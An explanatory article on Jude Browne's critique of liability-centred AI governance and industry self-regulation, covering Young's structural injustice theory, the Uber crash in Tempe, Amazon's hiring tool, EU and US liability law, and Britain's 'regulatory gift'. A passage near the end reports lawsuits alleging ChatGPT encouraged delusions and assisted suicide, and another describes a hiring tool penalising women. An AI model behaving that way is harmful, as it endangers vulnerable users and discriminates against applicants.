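# Jude Browne's critique of industry self-regulation and liability-centred AI governance

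## Jude Browne and the idea of structural injustice

Jude Browne is a political theorist at the University of Cambridge who writes about how governments deal with artificial intelligence (AI) and with reproductive and genetic technologies. She argues that company codes and binding laws on AI both serve mostly to find someone at fault, and so miss harms that grow out of ordinary, accepted conduct. Political philosophers call such harm structural injustice, though the term has no settled meaning. In their *Introduction* to the essay collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Browne and McKeown write of "a great deal of confusion" about it. Browne uses it narrowly, for harm to a group that results from many people and institutions acting within accepted laws and norms, and that cannot be traced to a wrongdoer.

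Jude Browne heads Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies and is a fellow of King's College, according to the University of Cambridge's profile, *Professor Jude Browne*. Her first book, published in 2006, was about sex segregation in the labour market. She developed her critique of technology governance later, over about five years. In *The Regulatory Gift* (2020), she described a kind of deregulation that a government openly designs to suit the regulated industry and presents as good for the public. Her chapter on AI and structural injustice followed in *Feminist AI* (2023), which she edited with three colleagues as part of a two-year Cambridge project on gender and technology, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Also in 2023, she published an article on the "untraceability" of structural injustice, and a version of it became a chapter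 of *What Is Structural Injustice?* the next year. On 3 May 2024 she gave a public lecture on the theme, which King's College lists as *Alan Turing Lecture 2024 'AI and Political Responsibility'*. Her chapter on public regulators appeared that October in Mantouvalou and Wolff's *Structural Injustice and the Law* (2024). Much of this work fed into her book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, which Cambridge University Press published in February 2025. She is now preparing another book, with a co-author, on lay governance, her proposal for giving members of the public a larger part in regulators' decisions.

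### Sandy's search for a flat

The idea that injustice can be built into social arrangements is old. The philosopher Lewis Gordon, a contributor to Browne and McKeown's volume, finds it in W. E. B. Du Bois and other anti-slavery and anti-colonial writers. But the current debate starts from the American political theorist Iris Marion Young. Her *Responsibility for Justice*, unfinished when she died in 2006 and published in 2011, is now the central text on the subject. She had set out much of the argument earlier in a lecture at the University of Kansas, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), which opens with the story of a woman called Sandy.

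Sandy is a single mother of two who rents in the centre of an American city. She has to move out because a developer has bought the building and plans to turn it into condominiums. She doesn't much mind, because the building is falling apart, she thinks the rent is too high, and she spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She looks for somewhere closer to work, but most of the housing near the mall is single-family homes, and the few flats are very expensive. The suburban flats she can afford are mostly on the far side of the city, and in the city itself she finds few that are decent, affordable and in an area where her children would be safe. The bus journey would be long in either case, so she decides to buy a car and makes the payments with money she had meant for rent. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait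 is about two years.

After two months of searching, with eviction close, Sandy settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from the mall. The children will share the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. Then the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent. Her savings went on the down payment for the car. She cannot take the flat, and she now faces homelessness. (In Browne's retelling Sandy works in the city centre and not in a suburb, which changes the route of the commute but nothing in the argument.)

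Nobody in this story has treated Sandy badly. An agent at a flat-finding service went out of his way to help her, and landlords normally ask for deposits of that size. Sandy has a steady job and looks after her children well, so her trouble is not due to any failing of her own. Young also denies that it is bad luck, like a lightning strike, because a shortage of decent, affordable housing is predictable in a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit building.

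Other people's reasonable decisions combine to produce the shortage. The sale of Sandy's building is one example. Well-paid young professionals decide that they would rather live in the centre than in an outlying suburb, which gives investors a reason to finance developers, and developers a reason to convert old rental blocks. Someone who buys one of the new condominiums may know that such purchases help to push out poorer tenants, yet no one can say that this buyer's decision made Sandy's landlord sell.

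Homes near the mall are also expensive because many people think of suburbs as more comfortable places to live. Because they act on that belief, the suburbs gain better schools and shops, while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money and become less safe, as people had assumed they were. Sandy shares the preference and competes for the same homes as everyone else who has it. Planners decided long ago where the highways and rail lines would run, and those decisions now help to determine how far an affordable flat is from a job. The distance forces Sandy to buy a car, which on a sales clerk's wage uses up the money for a deposit. Browne's version of the example adds stagnant wages, expensive childcare and shrinking job opportunities.

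Young calls Sandy's predicament a structural injustice. She defines a social structure as the arrangement of positions, such as tenant, owner or head of a zoning board, that opens some options to the people who occupy them and closes others. Structures exist only through what people do. They last because people act on the rules and resources they find in place and so pass them on, often with results that nobody wanted. A structural injustice is harm that people suffer through such processes, in which many people take part and many of them cannot trace a causal link between their own actions and any particular part of the outcome.

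Young still holds that banks that redline, or refuse loans to whole districts, and landlords who let their buildings decay deserve blame and some form of punishment. Their misconduct is part of any full explanation of what happens to poor tenants, but it does not explain the general shortage, for which she finds no one in particular to blame.

### Liability and social connection

The usual response to a harm is to ask who caused it. Young calls this the liability model, and it covers moral judgements as well as legal ones. Whoever is judging identifies a person, company or government as the cause of the harm, asks whether that agent acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and then assigns blame, punishment or a duty to compensate. Compulsion and excusable ignorance reduce or remove responsibility. Young also includes strict liability, under which the law holds people answerable for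 harm they neither intended nor could control, as when one person's property damages another's.

The model identifies few people who could be blamed for Sandy's situation, and the landlord is the most obvious. He did not have to sell, and he could have made sure that Sandy found a decent flat within reach of her job. But landlords are not expected to do this by law or custom, and Young points out that starting to expect it would itself be a structural change, since it would give the owners of buildings more influence over who lives where.

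In her alternative, people bear responsibility for a structural injustice because their own actions help to keep the process going, whether or not anyone can match a given act to a given victim. She called this political responsibility in the 2003 lecture, and in the 2006 article *Responsibility and Global Justice* she called the approach the social connection model. It differs from liability in several ways. A guilty verdict against one person normally clears the other suspects, but finding that some landlords broke the law does not release everyone else who contributes to the shortage. Liability also treats a harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, which is itself in question here. Political responsibility looks mainly forward, to changing an ongoing process such as a housing shortage, while liability looks mainly back to a finished event. History still matters because it helps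 explain how the process works, not because it identifies culprits.

Young leaves open what each person must do. In 2003 she stressed this discretion by distinguishing a duty, which prescribes an act, from a responsibility, which sets an outcome to work towards and leaves the means to judgement. By 2006 she had added that people can discharge the responsibility only through collective action. To guide their judgement, she suggested that people consider how they are connected to an injustice, how much power they have over it, what privileges they draw from it and what interest they have in changing it. An affluent home buyer, for example, has privilege but little power, and might do most by joining others to press officials or large property firms. Tenants like Sandy share the responsibility too, which under a liability model would amount to blaming the victim. Young includes them because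 they have the most to gain from change and often understand the problem best.

She also had a practical motive. People who are accused tend to defend themselves or blame someone else, which makes it harder for a city to get the cooperation it needs from its lenders, planners, owners and tenants.

The two models draw on a distinction that Young adapted from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), Arendt argues that people can be responsible for things they have not done, but cannot be guilty of them. Guilt "always singles out" a particular person for a particular act. Her example is post-war Germany, where the cry "We are all guilty" sounded noble but in practice helped to excuse the people who had committed the crimes, because "where all are guilty, nobody is." For Young, spreading guilt across everyone who rents or buys a home would let the redlining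 bank off lightly and would wrongly treat the tenants and buyers as guilty.

Young also takes her use of the word "political" from Arendt. It refers to people acting together to make or change something public, often most effectively through the state, though not only through it. The two disagree about the source of the responsibility. Arendt linked it to belonging to a political community. Young thought people's conduct connects them to an injustice, and she called it "a mystification" to hold them responsible merely as members, apart from anything they had done or failed to do.

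### Untraceability and structural actions

Young repeatedly argued that nobody can trace structural injustice to particular agents, but she usually qualified the claim with "in most cases" or "for the most part". In her chapter in Browne and McKeown, Browne drops the qualification and makes untraceability the defining characteristic of structural injustice, because the causes are too many and too entangled for anyone to tie the harm to a particular agent at a given time and place. If someone can trace the harm, it is some other kind of injustice, and the liability model is the right tool. Browne says that she draws selectively on the parts of Young's unfinished work that concern untraceability, that the resulting account is stricter than anything in Young, and that her purpose is to see where the idea leads.

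Browne also introduces a term of her own, "structural action", for habits, expressed beliefs and acts that "we might speculate" have some convoluted connection to an injustice but that no one can meaningfully trace to it. In the appendix to the 2025 book, *Legal, Moral and Structural Actions, Injustices and Responsibilities*, she describes them as "legitimate" (her quotation marks) pursuits of private interest. Legitimate here means acceptable under the laws and moral norms of a particular society, so the same act may be a structural action in one country and a wrong in another.

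Browne's own example is Rosa, who rents a house in the suburbs of London with her partner and children because she has to live within commuting distance of a job in the centre. Housing is scarce, competition drives up the price, and some Londoners end up homeless. Rosa's tenancy is part of that market. But the circumstances of any one homeless person may include family poverty, bad schooling, an abusive relationship or mental illness, and no one can trace that person's homelessness to Rosa's lease. In Browne's view, Rosa is responsible to the extent that she helps to reproduce the background conditions, but she is not at fault.

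The strict definition also excludes much that other writers call structural, such as human trafficking. Poverty may well make people vulnerable to traffickers, and that poverty may have structural causes, but the trafficking itself is a wrong that somebody commits, and Browne places it under liability. She treats police misconduct the same way. Several contributors to the volume, including McKeown, count readily traceable injustices as structural, so the disagreement is partly over how much the word "structural" should cover.

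The phrase "at a given time and place" allows for change. In Browne's example, people fifty years ago could not have known that their daily habits were altering the climate, so those habits were structural actions. Once scientists established the connection, some of that behaviour became subject to moral expectations, such as recycling plastics, and some to law, such as bans on certain uses of plastic. Browne calls this change from untraceable to traceable a transition, and thinks Young's account is too static to accommodate it. She suggests in a footnote that connections may also become harder to trace when people hand tasks to deep neural networks, the layered computer models behind much of today's AI, because it is often unclear how they reach a decision. Some injustices may never become traceable, but Browne does not think this is a reason to ignore them.

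Browne also changes how political responsibility relates to legal and moral responsibility. Young kept it separate from both and looked to civil society to exercise it. In Browne's appendix, political responsibility is the wider category, consisting of the duty to obey the law, the duty to respect existing moral norms, and a "discretionary structural responsibility" for untraceable harm. Only the last corresponds to what Young meant. Browne describes it as imperfect, by analogy with imperfect duties in moral philosophy, such as charity, which bind people without fixing how much they must do or for whom. She extends a theory about housing to government by assigning this responsibility to the state and other institutions as well as to individuals and civil society.

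Browne begins the 2025 book with Young, although Young did not work on the governance of technology. In the published summary of the first chapter, *The Problem of Structural Injustice* (2025), Browne explains that most thinking about technology governance rests on liability, and that Young's work makes it possible to explore the limits of a politics based on liability. Browne applies the question in the chapter's subtitle, "Where No One Is Liable, Who Is Responsible?", throughout the book, first to AI and then to egg freezing and genetic selection.

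## Why Browne thinks liability misses part of the harm from AI

Browne does not want governments to give up on liability for AI. In the published summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth* (2025), her book's chapter on AI, she calls fault-based approaches "vital" for combating injustice that AI makes worse. She objects to relying on them alone. Her argument, pieced together from that summary and from her chapter on untraceability in Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), runs roughly like this:

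1. To hold someone liable for a harm, a court or a critic has to connect the harm to a particular person, company or public body.
2. Some harms come out of so many ordinary, accepted acts that nobody can make this connection at a given time and place.
3. Such harms can still be injustices. They differ from bad luck because people's own conduct sustains the arrangements that produce them.
4. A government that acts only where it can find a liable party will therefore ignore some injustices, or waste effort looking for culprits.
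5. The growing use of AI contributes to harms of this kind, alongside others that do have culprits.
6. Most AI governance tries to find or deter the people directly responsible for a harm.
7. AI therefore also needs a politics that changes the conditions behind a harm without first proving fault.

Browne's conclusion is modest because it requires only that some harm from AI has no culprit, even if most does. Her philosophical critics mostly argue that liability can cover every injustice. Recent law gives a separate reason to doubt that AI governance focuses on fault as much as she says.

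### The crash in Tempe

Browne illustrates the usual approach with the death of Elaine Herzberg. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit her as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car needed a human safety driver at all times. The driver that night, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming the television show *The Voice*, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Whether she was negligent is a question of liability, and Browne grants that it may not be simple. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years' probation.

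Browne then asks which decisions humans will still make in the future, and why it matters. A verdict on Vasquez could not answer these questions. Car makers, software firms, city officials and passengers all have acceptable reasons to let machines do more of the driving, but none of them decides how much people in general will keep doing for themselves.

However, companies and governments can also be at fault, not just one driver or society at large. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes without assigning legal blame, found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber supervised its safety drivers poorly, and that Arizona did too little to oversee the testing. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a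 position like Vasquez's, in which, AIhub explains, a person takes the blame when an automated system fails. Investigators traced each of these causes to a specific party, so a wider search for liability could have reached them without a theory of structural injustice.

Browne's question about human decisions goes further, but it does not yet identify a harm. Her definition of structural injustice requires a group that is worse off, and it is hard to say who loses from automated decisions in general. Paid work is a better example for her argument.

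### Hiring tools and the loss of paid work

Browne's book covers a tool Amazon built to sort job applications, which marked down women. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and scrapped it after finding that it penalised CVs containing the word "women's". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that US civil rights law makes employers responsible for ensuring that their hiring tools do not discriminate, so an applicant rejected by such a tool has an employer to sue.

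If thousands of firms lawfully automate one task after another, there may be less paid work overall. Browne is more interested in this decline than in the familiar stories of a robot replacing a driver or a doctor. A school-leaver who cannot find a first job may be one of its victims, yet no court could identify which job that person would otherwise have had or which firm's software eliminated it. Browne treats the decline as an established fact, but it is partly a forecast, since total employment can hold up while particular kinds of work disappear.

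Untraceability explains less of liability's failure in the labour market than Browne suggests. Often the cause of the harm is obvious, but nobody did anything wrong. When a call centre replaces two hundred staff with a chatbot, it is clear who made the decision and who lost by it. The staff may get notice and severance pay, but they usually have no further claim, because the firm broke no rule.

Some philosophers would not rely on liability alone to deal with the hiring tool either. Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that research on algorithmic fairness, as currently scoped, does not accommodate structural injustice. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, argue that fairness in AI should aim for a more just social structure, and Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, propose a structural approach to AI governance as a whole. Amazon's tool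 partly supports their view, because it learned its bias from a decade in which most applicants were men, and a lawsuit over the software would not change who applies.

### Rocks, switches and Rosa's rent

With mixed cases like this in mind, Madison Powers and Ruth Faden doubt in *Structural Injustice* (2019) that anyone can separate injustices with benign origins from those with "morally more tainted" ones. They count human trafficking and voter suppression as structural. Browne replies that such acts belong under liability, though she concedes that the parts of a case may be hard to disentangle. Her reply works if the distinction between structural injustice and liability applies to each cause of a harm rather than to the whole case. The hiring tool might then warrant both a lawsuit and changes in who trains as an engineer. But she offers no way to decide how much of a mixed harm is structural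 and how much falls under liability.

Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald, writing in 2016 about consumers and labour injustice, think Young drew liability too narrowly. In their example, ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car. Any five of them could have done it, so no single person's push was necessary. They can still be jointly and severally liable, so the car's owner can recover the full cost from any one of them. Browne agrees, but points out that Young's version of liability already covers all ten, and that pushing a rock at a car is a wrongful act, unlike renting a house.

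Barry and Macdonald have a better argument than the one about the rock. In a passage Browne quotes in a footnote, they argue that what matters is whether an agent could reasonably have foreseen the harm and avoided it without great sacrifice, not whether the agent intended it. Rosa, the London tenant in Browne's example, has to live within reach of her job, but a large company deciding what to automate may have real alternatives. McKeown, Browne's co-editor, builds her own account around powerful agents of that sort.

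Browne says her most difficult challenge comes from Andrea Sangiovanni. In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), he adapts a thought experiment by Derek Parfit about a torture machine with fifty million switches. Each switch adds an imperceptible amount of current, and together they cause severe pain. The switches also control people's house lights, so nobody can turn on a lamp without adding to the torture, and everyone knows this. The only way out is for people to organise and rewire the network. Sangiovanni argues that indifference in such a case treats the victim as an inferior. He thinks structural injustice works the same way and is a form of indirect discrimination, in which seemingly legitimate behaviour disadvantages a particular social group. If he is right, structural injustice would fall within liability.

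Browne answers that torture is far from the ordinary conditions Young was describing, and that the wiring makes the connection too direct. Everyone knows who is on the circuit and what would stop the pain. Jugov (2025) develops this reply in *What is Structural Injustice?*, a review of the essay collection, arguing that people involved in global capitalism or racism are much less sure how to stop taking part than people in the torture case, who know exactly what they ought to do.

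Browne's appeal to ordinary conditions is weak, since Sangiovanni deliberately made the harmful act as ordinary as switching on a lamp. She also says that some "fairly common-sense alterations" to the lighting would solve the problem, but no individual in his example can make them alone, which is also what she says about housing. The point about knowledge is stronger. If it is right, the boundary between structural injustice and liability depends on how much people have found out.

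In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objects that no responsibility can be purely forward-looking. She argues that someone who ought to take up a responsibility and does not is guilty of having failed once the time for acting has passed.

Browne replies with what she calls the liability scale problem. Rosa could campaign for affordable housing and persuade others to join her, which Browne thinks would be worth doing. But London's homelessness is only one of the injustices to which Rosa's daily life remotely contributes. Browne asks whether Rosa must actively take up 2,000 of them, or 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000. She says Nussbaum's account would require Rosa to take up all of them, which would make politics impossible.

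Browne therefore calls political responsibility imperfect. She got the idea from a passing remark by another critic, Jeffrey Reiman, who suggested in 2012 that Sandy, the tenant in Young's story, might be the victim of a misfortune that calls for something like charity. Browne rejects the comparison to misfortune but keeps the open-ended form of the duty. She compares this duty to the economist Amartya Sen's view of human rights. Sen argues that nobody can do everything that everyone's rights require, so each person has to set priorities and judge where they can make a difference. Browne accepts that this will sometimes amount to little or nothing.

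Her answer shows that Rosa need not do everything, but it does not excuse someone who does nothing about any injustice, year after year. A person can fail in an imperfect duty such as charity by neglecting it altogether, so Nussbaum's point still holds for the most persistent neglect.

The scale problem also applies better to private individuals than to governments. A housing ministry has staff, money and a defined task, and cannot excuse its neglect of housing by pointing to 20,000 other injustices. Jugov discusses Nussbaum's related worry that giving states and political elites a "free pass" for past neglect may weaken their incentive to act. The legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou, in *Structural Injustice and Workers' Rights* (2023), holds the state responsible for legal rules that look legitimate but leave disadvantaged workers open to exploitation. Browne wants the state to take on political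 responsibility, so she has to explain why its past failures should not count as faults.

### When a harm becomes traceable

Browne describes a transition in which an untraceable harm becomes traceable as knowledge grows, so the boundary between structural injustice and liability can move. She thinks political responsibility comes before we sort injustices into these types. When Greta Thunberg addresses a climate conference, she asks governments and companies to stop abuses they already know about, and asks everyone to change how their societies work. Young's account separates these two demands, but Browne thinks they belong together.

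Browne takes her climate example from a remark by David Attenborough in 2019. Her claim that people fifty years earlier could not have known is fair to most people who drove a car in 1969, but scientific advisers warned the US president about carbon dioxide in 1965. Experts, or a company's own researchers, may be able to trace a harm long before the public can, so whether a harm is traceable depends on who is looking as well as when and where. This matters especially for AI, because developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do.

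AI could move the boundary in either direction. Browne observes that machine learning can reveal previously unseen patterns in the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people, for instance through data from wearable devices. But deep neural networks may also hide connections. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a similar difficulty with proposals to have a human check each AI decision. If nobody understands how a system reached its conclusion, the checker cannot justify the result and can at best explain why someone used the system.

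Opacity alone does not make a harm structural. A rejected applicant may know which employer used the software but not why it gave her a low score. Her difficulty is proving her case, and legislators can ease it by changing who has to prove what.

### What liability law now covers

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 before it became law, though Buddeberg lists it as adopted. A revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects whether or not they were careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if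 the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

So liability need not involve blame, and claimants do not always have to prove every link in the chain. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California even allowed women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share, although nobody could tell which firm had made which pills. Browne attributes to Young the view that all tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, requires harm to be traceable to a particular agent. *Sindell* is an exception. Even so, the women had a recognised injury, a harmful product and a limited group of manufacturers to sue. The EU directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The school-leaver who cannot find a first job could not rely on *Sindell*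 or the directive.

In her chapter summary, Browne calls the EU AI Act the most comprehensive political attempt to "locate (or deter)" those directly responsible for harm. This description fits only in part, because much of the act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. It bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must manage risks, check training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules even if nobody has been harmed.

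In her 2024 chapter, Browne calls for legal responsibilities that people and institutions must meet without anyone establishing them as "agents of fault", and many of the act's duties match that description. This weakens a reply she could make, that a fined company is still a party at fault. Her complaint makes more sense as an objection to what the duties cover. They aim to make each system safe and keep it from violating people's rights, but they do not address how much paid work should remain for people. The outright bans come closest to addressing her structural question, because they rule out certain uses of AI for everyone.

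American states have also moved towards duties that apply before harm occurs. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several later state bills put less weight on liability and more on transparency, requiring major developers to publish their safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a proposed US framework, argues that liability for severe harms would back up the other obligations with consequences, but that the proposal leaves it as a single principle.

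Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives liability a larger role. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should pay for the harm those systems cause, even if nobody proves negligence. This would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought to require. Extreme catastrophes are a problem for this scheme because the developer could not pay for the harm and there might be nobody left to sue. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, and would require developers to carry insurance.

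Weil's proposal weakens the contrast between backward-looking liability and forward-looking politics, because the damages are meant to change what developers do next. But it depends on smaller accidents happening first and reaching a court. It also concerns harm from an identifiable developer's system, so it does not answer Browne's argument about paid work.

Congress has passed no such law. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according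 to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Courts already have many claims about harm from AI to decide under existing law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

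These suits concern one company and one product, so on Browne's account they fall under liability. But a suicide can have many causes, including family trouble and mental illness, as can the homelessness that Browne says nobody can trace to Rosa's lease. The difference may be that a conversation with a chatbot can leave a written record for a court to examine, while Rosa's rent payments leave no comparable evidence connecting her to a particular homeless person.

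## Voluntary ethics codes, deregulation and the power of technology companies

AI companies wrote many of the rules they follow. The earlier of Browne's two complaints about such rules concerns who controls them. In *The Regulatory Gift*, she argues that a regulator must be able to make decisions independently of politicians and people who stand to profit. She therefore finds the claim that an industry serves the public by policing itself "often unconvincing". She was writing about regulation in general, in an article about public bodies and fertility clinics, not about AI codes.

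In her 2025 book, Browne groups AI ethics frameworks with data protection law, licensing laws and international bans on human cloning as measures that rest on liability. She thinks these measures are important but that none of them addresses structural injustice.

A government could address the first complaint by turning a code into law and having an independent body enforce it, as the EU has partly done with its AI Act. The second complaint would remain, because a company could fully obey a strictly enforced code against biased or unsafe products and still add to the loss of paid work.

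Some codes have wider aims. Browne's book discusses *AI in the UK*, a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee proposed five principles for a voluntary code. Three deal with fair and intelligible systems, data rights, and machines with the power to hurt or deceive people. The other two say that AI should serve the common good, and that all citizens have a right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it. But only a government can provide that education, and no software company could be found to have broken the principle, so it fits poorly in a voluntary code for developers.

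Companies also have to be able to put their codes into practice. For *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development* (2024), Browne, Drage and McInerney collected data from staff at a major AI company in 2020 and 2021. The word "bias" confused staff so much that it did not serve the ethical purpose the company intended. Staff did not necessarily see a connection between the company's diversity and inclusion programmes and the products they were building. They worried particularly about unwieldy older systems, which were hard to monitor and hindered newer, more ethical products. The study covers one company before the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the industry today. Still, these problems would make it harder for a company to follow its own code, even if it sincerely wanted to.

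### Britain's "pro-innovation" approach

Browne's test case is Britain, which chose not to write a general law on AI. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, *A Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, with five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. The government asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields but gave them no new legal duty to do so.

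Browne argues that this approach fails to address the structural injustices that come with growing use of AI. Her conclusion is plausible because of how the approach divides responsibility among regulators. The medicines regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool is safe, and the data protection regulator can check whether a hiring tool handles CVs lawfully, but neither is responsible for assessing how much paid work will remain once most hospitals and employers have bought such tools.

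Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, so AI companies in Britain still answered mainly to general laws, such as those on data protection, equality and consumer rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened data protection law by letting organisations make more decisions about people through automation alone, provided they offer safeguards such as human review. In 2023 the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced models, but gave it no power to block their release.

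### The regulatory gift

Political scientists usually explain weak regulation by regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Capture need not involve bribes. Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, said that banks had made regulators' lives extraordinarily difficult by putting so much money, time and legal effort into arguing that they were following the rules.

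Browne thinks the idea of regulatory capture doesn't cover a kind of deregulation that governments design themselves. Her main example is the reform of Britain's public bodies, often called quangos, which run or regulate services at arm's length from ministers. Before 2011 there were more than 900, and politicians across the parties agreed that this was too many. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers abolish, merge or change them, in many cases without the kind of parliamentary debate that had gone into creating them. By 2015 the government reported that it had abolished 290, merged another 165 into fewer than 70, and saved £3 billion.

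A regulatory gift in Browne's sense has four features, and she finds all of them in these reforms and the laws that followed:

- Public narrative: the government openly sides with business. The Cabinet Office's efficiency team used the slogan "Government is open for business".
- Reduction objective: the main aim is less regulation, on the grounds that regulation holds back the economy. Regulators that imposed £1 of new costs on business had to find £2 of savings, and ministers later raised this to £3.
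- Corrective justification: the government presents the cuts as a cure for something wrong with regulators, such as waste, secrecy or a lack of democratic control.
- Dynamic function: the reform goes on changing how regulators behave. A "growth duty" in the Deregulation Act 2015 told them to consider economic growth when they made decisions, and reviews every three years made each body justify its existence.

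The gift differs from regulatory capture because the government initiates it. It is also made in public, and ministers hope voters will credit them with understanding the economy. Business groups help by praising the reform, as the Confederation of British Industry did in 2016. Capture also usually distorts the rules of one regulator, while a government can change hundreds of regulators at once. Browne sees the same pattern in President Trump's 2017 order that federal agencies remove two regulations for every new one. Trump raised the number to ten in January 2025, after returning to office.

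Browne admits in a footnote that intent may be hard to establish in practice. In January 2025 the British government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies, as part of a public push for regulators to do more for growth. This looks like a gift to industry, but it could also be a sign of capture, because the interim chair the government chose, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. Gifts and capture can also reinforce each other. Browne warns that regulators who need industry's approval to survive may become easier to capture.

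### The fertility regulator

Browne closely examines one public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Parliament created it in 1990, after a report by a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to license fertility clinics and embryo research and to advise ministers. The committee wanted an authority independent of government, health authorities and research institutions. In a debate on the 2011 reforms, one peer said the two Houses had spent more than 100 hours on the authority's legislation.

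Ministers planned to abolish the HFEA and give its duties to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services. The HFEA survived after passionate debate inside and outside Parliament, but it was under strain. By 2016 it had 66 staff, a recruitment freeze and a deficit of about £885,000. Fees from clinics and research centres made up 79% of its income. It therefore had to raise money from the businesses it regulated while showing ministers that it did not burden those businesses.

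The HFEA's board thought a duty to promote growth "undermines the delicate balance" between science and society's concerns about it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics called such a duty either unnecessary or pernicious. It argued that regulators should already be avoiding disproportionate rules, and that they should not weaken a justified rule because it costs money.

This is good evidence of pressure, but Browne does not point to a bad licence or an unsafe treatment that resulted. During the same years, the HFEA recommended letting clinics use, under strict regulation, a technique that prevents some inherited diseases by combining material from two women's eggs or embryos. Parliament made it legal in 2015. In 2016 the HFEA licensed gene editing research on embryos at the Francis Crick Institute in London. Browne uses both decisions to show that good regulation can help science. They also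 suggest that the reforms had not yet stopped the HFEA from doing its job. Browne is suitably cautious in concluding that the gift may serve the public in some cases but could do serious damage.

### Why Browne still relies on the state

Young doubted that states could do much about structural injustice, because states tend to be beholden to companies and other private interests. Browne agrees that this is common but thinks it can change. Structural injustice persists through the habits of millions of people and institutions, and she sees little chance of changing those habits without the state's power to coordinate. Social movements can demand that employers share the gains from automation, for example, but they cannot make rules that bind every employer. Britain's public bodies employ some 300,000 people and have budgets of more than £220 billion, so Browne would rather redirect them than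 leave the task to civil society.

Browne distinguishes a minimal view of the role of regulators from a more substantive one. On the minimal view, regulators stop unsafe practices, corrupt practitioners and false advertising. Most businesses welcome this, because customers avoid a market they cannot trust. On the substantive view, regulators also try to anticipate how an industry will affect society and advise the government on how to reduce the harm. The growth duty makes this second role harder, because a regulator that raises awkward questions about an industry's future may appear to be failing at its task.

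Browne's proposal is difficult to achieve because it requires a government to give up an alliance it has publicly sought. The rescue of the HFEA shows that politicians can sometimes force ministers to back down. But the HFEA was an established institution with defenders in both Houses, whereas a regulator for AI's wider effects on society would first have to be created, against opposition from companies that already have ministers' attention.

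### McKeown on powerful agents

Maeve McKeown, Browne's co-editor, puts more of the responsibility on the powerful. In her chapter of their collection, she distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. It is pure when nobody intends, can foresee or can remedy the harm. It is avoidable when the harm is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but do not. It is deliberate when powerful agents keep it going because they benefit.

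McKeown reclassifies Young's housing example as avoidable, using the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of eviction in Milwaukee. Desmond reports that 90% of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers and 90% of tenants do not. A programme in the South Bronx gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Governments know about the problem and have remedies, so McKeown thinks they lack political will. Her example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, which she says clothing multinationals perpetuate through lobbying and weak industry standards. She doubts that pure cases exist, though climate change may be one.

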